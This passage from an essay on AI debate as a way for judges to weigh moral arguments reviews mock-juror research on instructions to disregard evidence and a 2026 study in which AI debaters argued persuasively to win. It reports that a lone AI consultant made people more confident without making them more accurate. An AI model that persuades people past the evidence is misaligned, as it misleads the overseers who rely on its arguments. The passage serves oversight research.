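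A log is practical when a system writes several drafts and a program chooses between them, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations. It is much less useful when the search happened during training, because an accurate log will show only one draft. The developers could disclose which kinds of story had won in practice debates, but the judge would struggle to adjust for that. A new version drawn from stories that A didn't write is a better check in this case, because it works even if nobody knows how A found its story.

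### Warning the judge

A warning is the easiest rule to add. Most of the relevant research is on mock jurors, who read about a trial and are told to ignore some of the evidence. Kari Edwards and Tamara Bryan studied such instructions in "Judgmental Biases Produced by Instructions to Disregard" (1997). Sherman and Kim (2002) report that, in this study, the evidence jurors were told to disregard influenced them more when it was emotional.

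Sherman and Kim also proposed that people's liking or dislike of something may outlast the facts behind it. If they are right, B may prove that A invented the parents' years of sacrifice, yet the judge may still feel the pity that detail aroused and might not notice that it is no longer justified.

Bjork and Bjork (2003) gave people names of non-famous people and told them either to remember or to forget the names. Those who had tried to forget were later more likely to think the names belonged to famous people. They still had the names in memory but had more trouble recalling where they came from. A judge who tries to put A's story out of mind might likewise keep the impression it made and lose track of its source.

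Other people overcorrect. *When Strong Evidence Has Less Impact Than Weak Evidence* (Schul and Goren, 1997) reports three experiments in which people read several testimonies and had to ignore one. Those who had to ignore a strong testimony adjusted their verdicts too much, compared with those who had to ignore a weaker one. A judge who knows the child's story is powerful might discount it so heavily that even the facts about the child's risk get too little weight.

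*When Objections Backfire* describes a 1977 experiment by Wolf and Montgomery in which firmly ordering mock jurors to disregard testimony made them more eager to consider it, and the testimony still influenced them. The proposed explanation is that the order seemed to threaten their freedom to decide for themselves.

Whether jurors follow an instruction to disregard evidence also depends on the reason for it. The research blog Data Colada describes a mock trial from a 1997 study by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers. A man is accused of killing his ex-wife and a neighbour, and the only strong evidence is an intercepted phone call in which he confesses. Jurors largely ignored the call when the judge said the recording was too poor to rely on, but not when the judge said the police had obtained it illegally. They could apparently set the confession aside, but many chose not to when they had no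 reason to think it was false.

This suggests that a warning should explain why a reaction may be unreliable. "You might feel the same about any of the five if you had heard their stories" gives the judge a reason to doubt the pity, which "The rules forbid you to consider pity" does not. But A may dispute that the judge's reaction is unreliable, so B should make this point as an argument. If the developers gave it as an official instruction, they would be taking B's side.

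Even after a well-explained warning, the judge doesn't know how much to adjust. The lesson that lowered giving to Rokia had this problem, and jurors in the experiments adjusted too little in some cases and too much in others. A variant works better here because a judge who responds to both the child's story and Hana's can see how much difference the story makes.

### Whether debate helps judges correct themselves

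In most of these experiments, people had to correct their own judgments without help, but in a debate the opponent helps them. Carro and colleagues' study of October 2026 measured how much an opponent helps on factual questions. It covered ten subjects, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes, with ten narrower questions on each. For example, one debater argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other that it had only funded exploratory research. Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words, with instructions to "use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and to treat winning as the main objective.

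The study included 507 people across five experiments. In the basic debate experiment, 92 people chose an answer, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points, because about 21% switched from the false answer to the true one and 4% switched the other way. Among people who started with a false view of the general subject, such as believing that supersonic aircraft had never worked, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

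Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for one answer without an opponent. Their accuracy hardly changed (51% to 49%), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. A persuasive speaker without an opponent can make people surer without making them more accurate, which is a good reason to let B respond to A's story.

But the comparison is weaker than it looks. The people who read debates started out less accurate than random guessing, so they had more room to improve. They ended up about 9 points more accurate than the people who questioned a consultant, but chance could easily produce a gap that size between groups this small. The researchers also didn't compare debates with and without rhetoric, and debaters discussing images of black holes have little chance to arouse pity. The study therefore can't show whether an opponent helps people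 resist an emotional appeal.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. When the judges were assigned no belief, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Google's small Gemma model fell from 72% to 48%. When they were told to start from a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. A developer can't assume that an AI judge will use B's variants well just because people might.

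In this study, when three people who had read the same debate voted, with more confident votes counting for more, the group's accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy further. Among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion led judges in the minority to change their answers more often than judges in the majority (25% compared with 8%), whether or not the majority was right. If developers use fresh copies of a model to judge variants, they should collect the verdicts separately. Even then, the copies may share a bias.

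### What researchers have tried

None of these four rules appears to have had a test in AI debates on moral questions. All of them remain proposals, though each has some related evidence:

| Rule | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Right to vary the case | Researchers have changed details of moral stories for people and AI models, but outside debates |
| Matched case | Experiments on joint evaluation, mostly about purchases, pay and public spending |
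| Disclosure of versions | Calculations like the one above, and experience with unpublished studies |
| Warning about biases | Experiments with mock jurors, donors, philosophers and AI models, but not with judges of moral debates |

A debater can already propose a variant in an ordinary speech, and some may have done so in the moral debates of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. But the judge didn't have to answer, and the experiment measured which debater won, not what the verdict depended on. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and varied the speaking order and the models' instructions. The models tried to agree on a verdict, so there was no separate judge whom an opponent could test with variants.

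Carro and colleagues considered using subjective questions in their 2026 study but decided against it. They reasoned that a change in a judge's opinion wouldn't show that the judgment had improved, and that such questions would need other measures, such as bias and fairness. They plan to pursue this in a separate paper.

One such measure could use the health authority's debate. Half the judges could hear A's story with the child's name and photograph, and half without. In a separate comparison, only half the judges could learn that the authority had promised the family the drug. Researchers would run both comparisons under ordinary rules, and again with the opponent allowed to vary the case. If the rule works, the name and photograph should affect the verdict less than under ordinary rules, while the promise should affect it just as much. If both affect it less, the rule has only led judges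 to ignore A.
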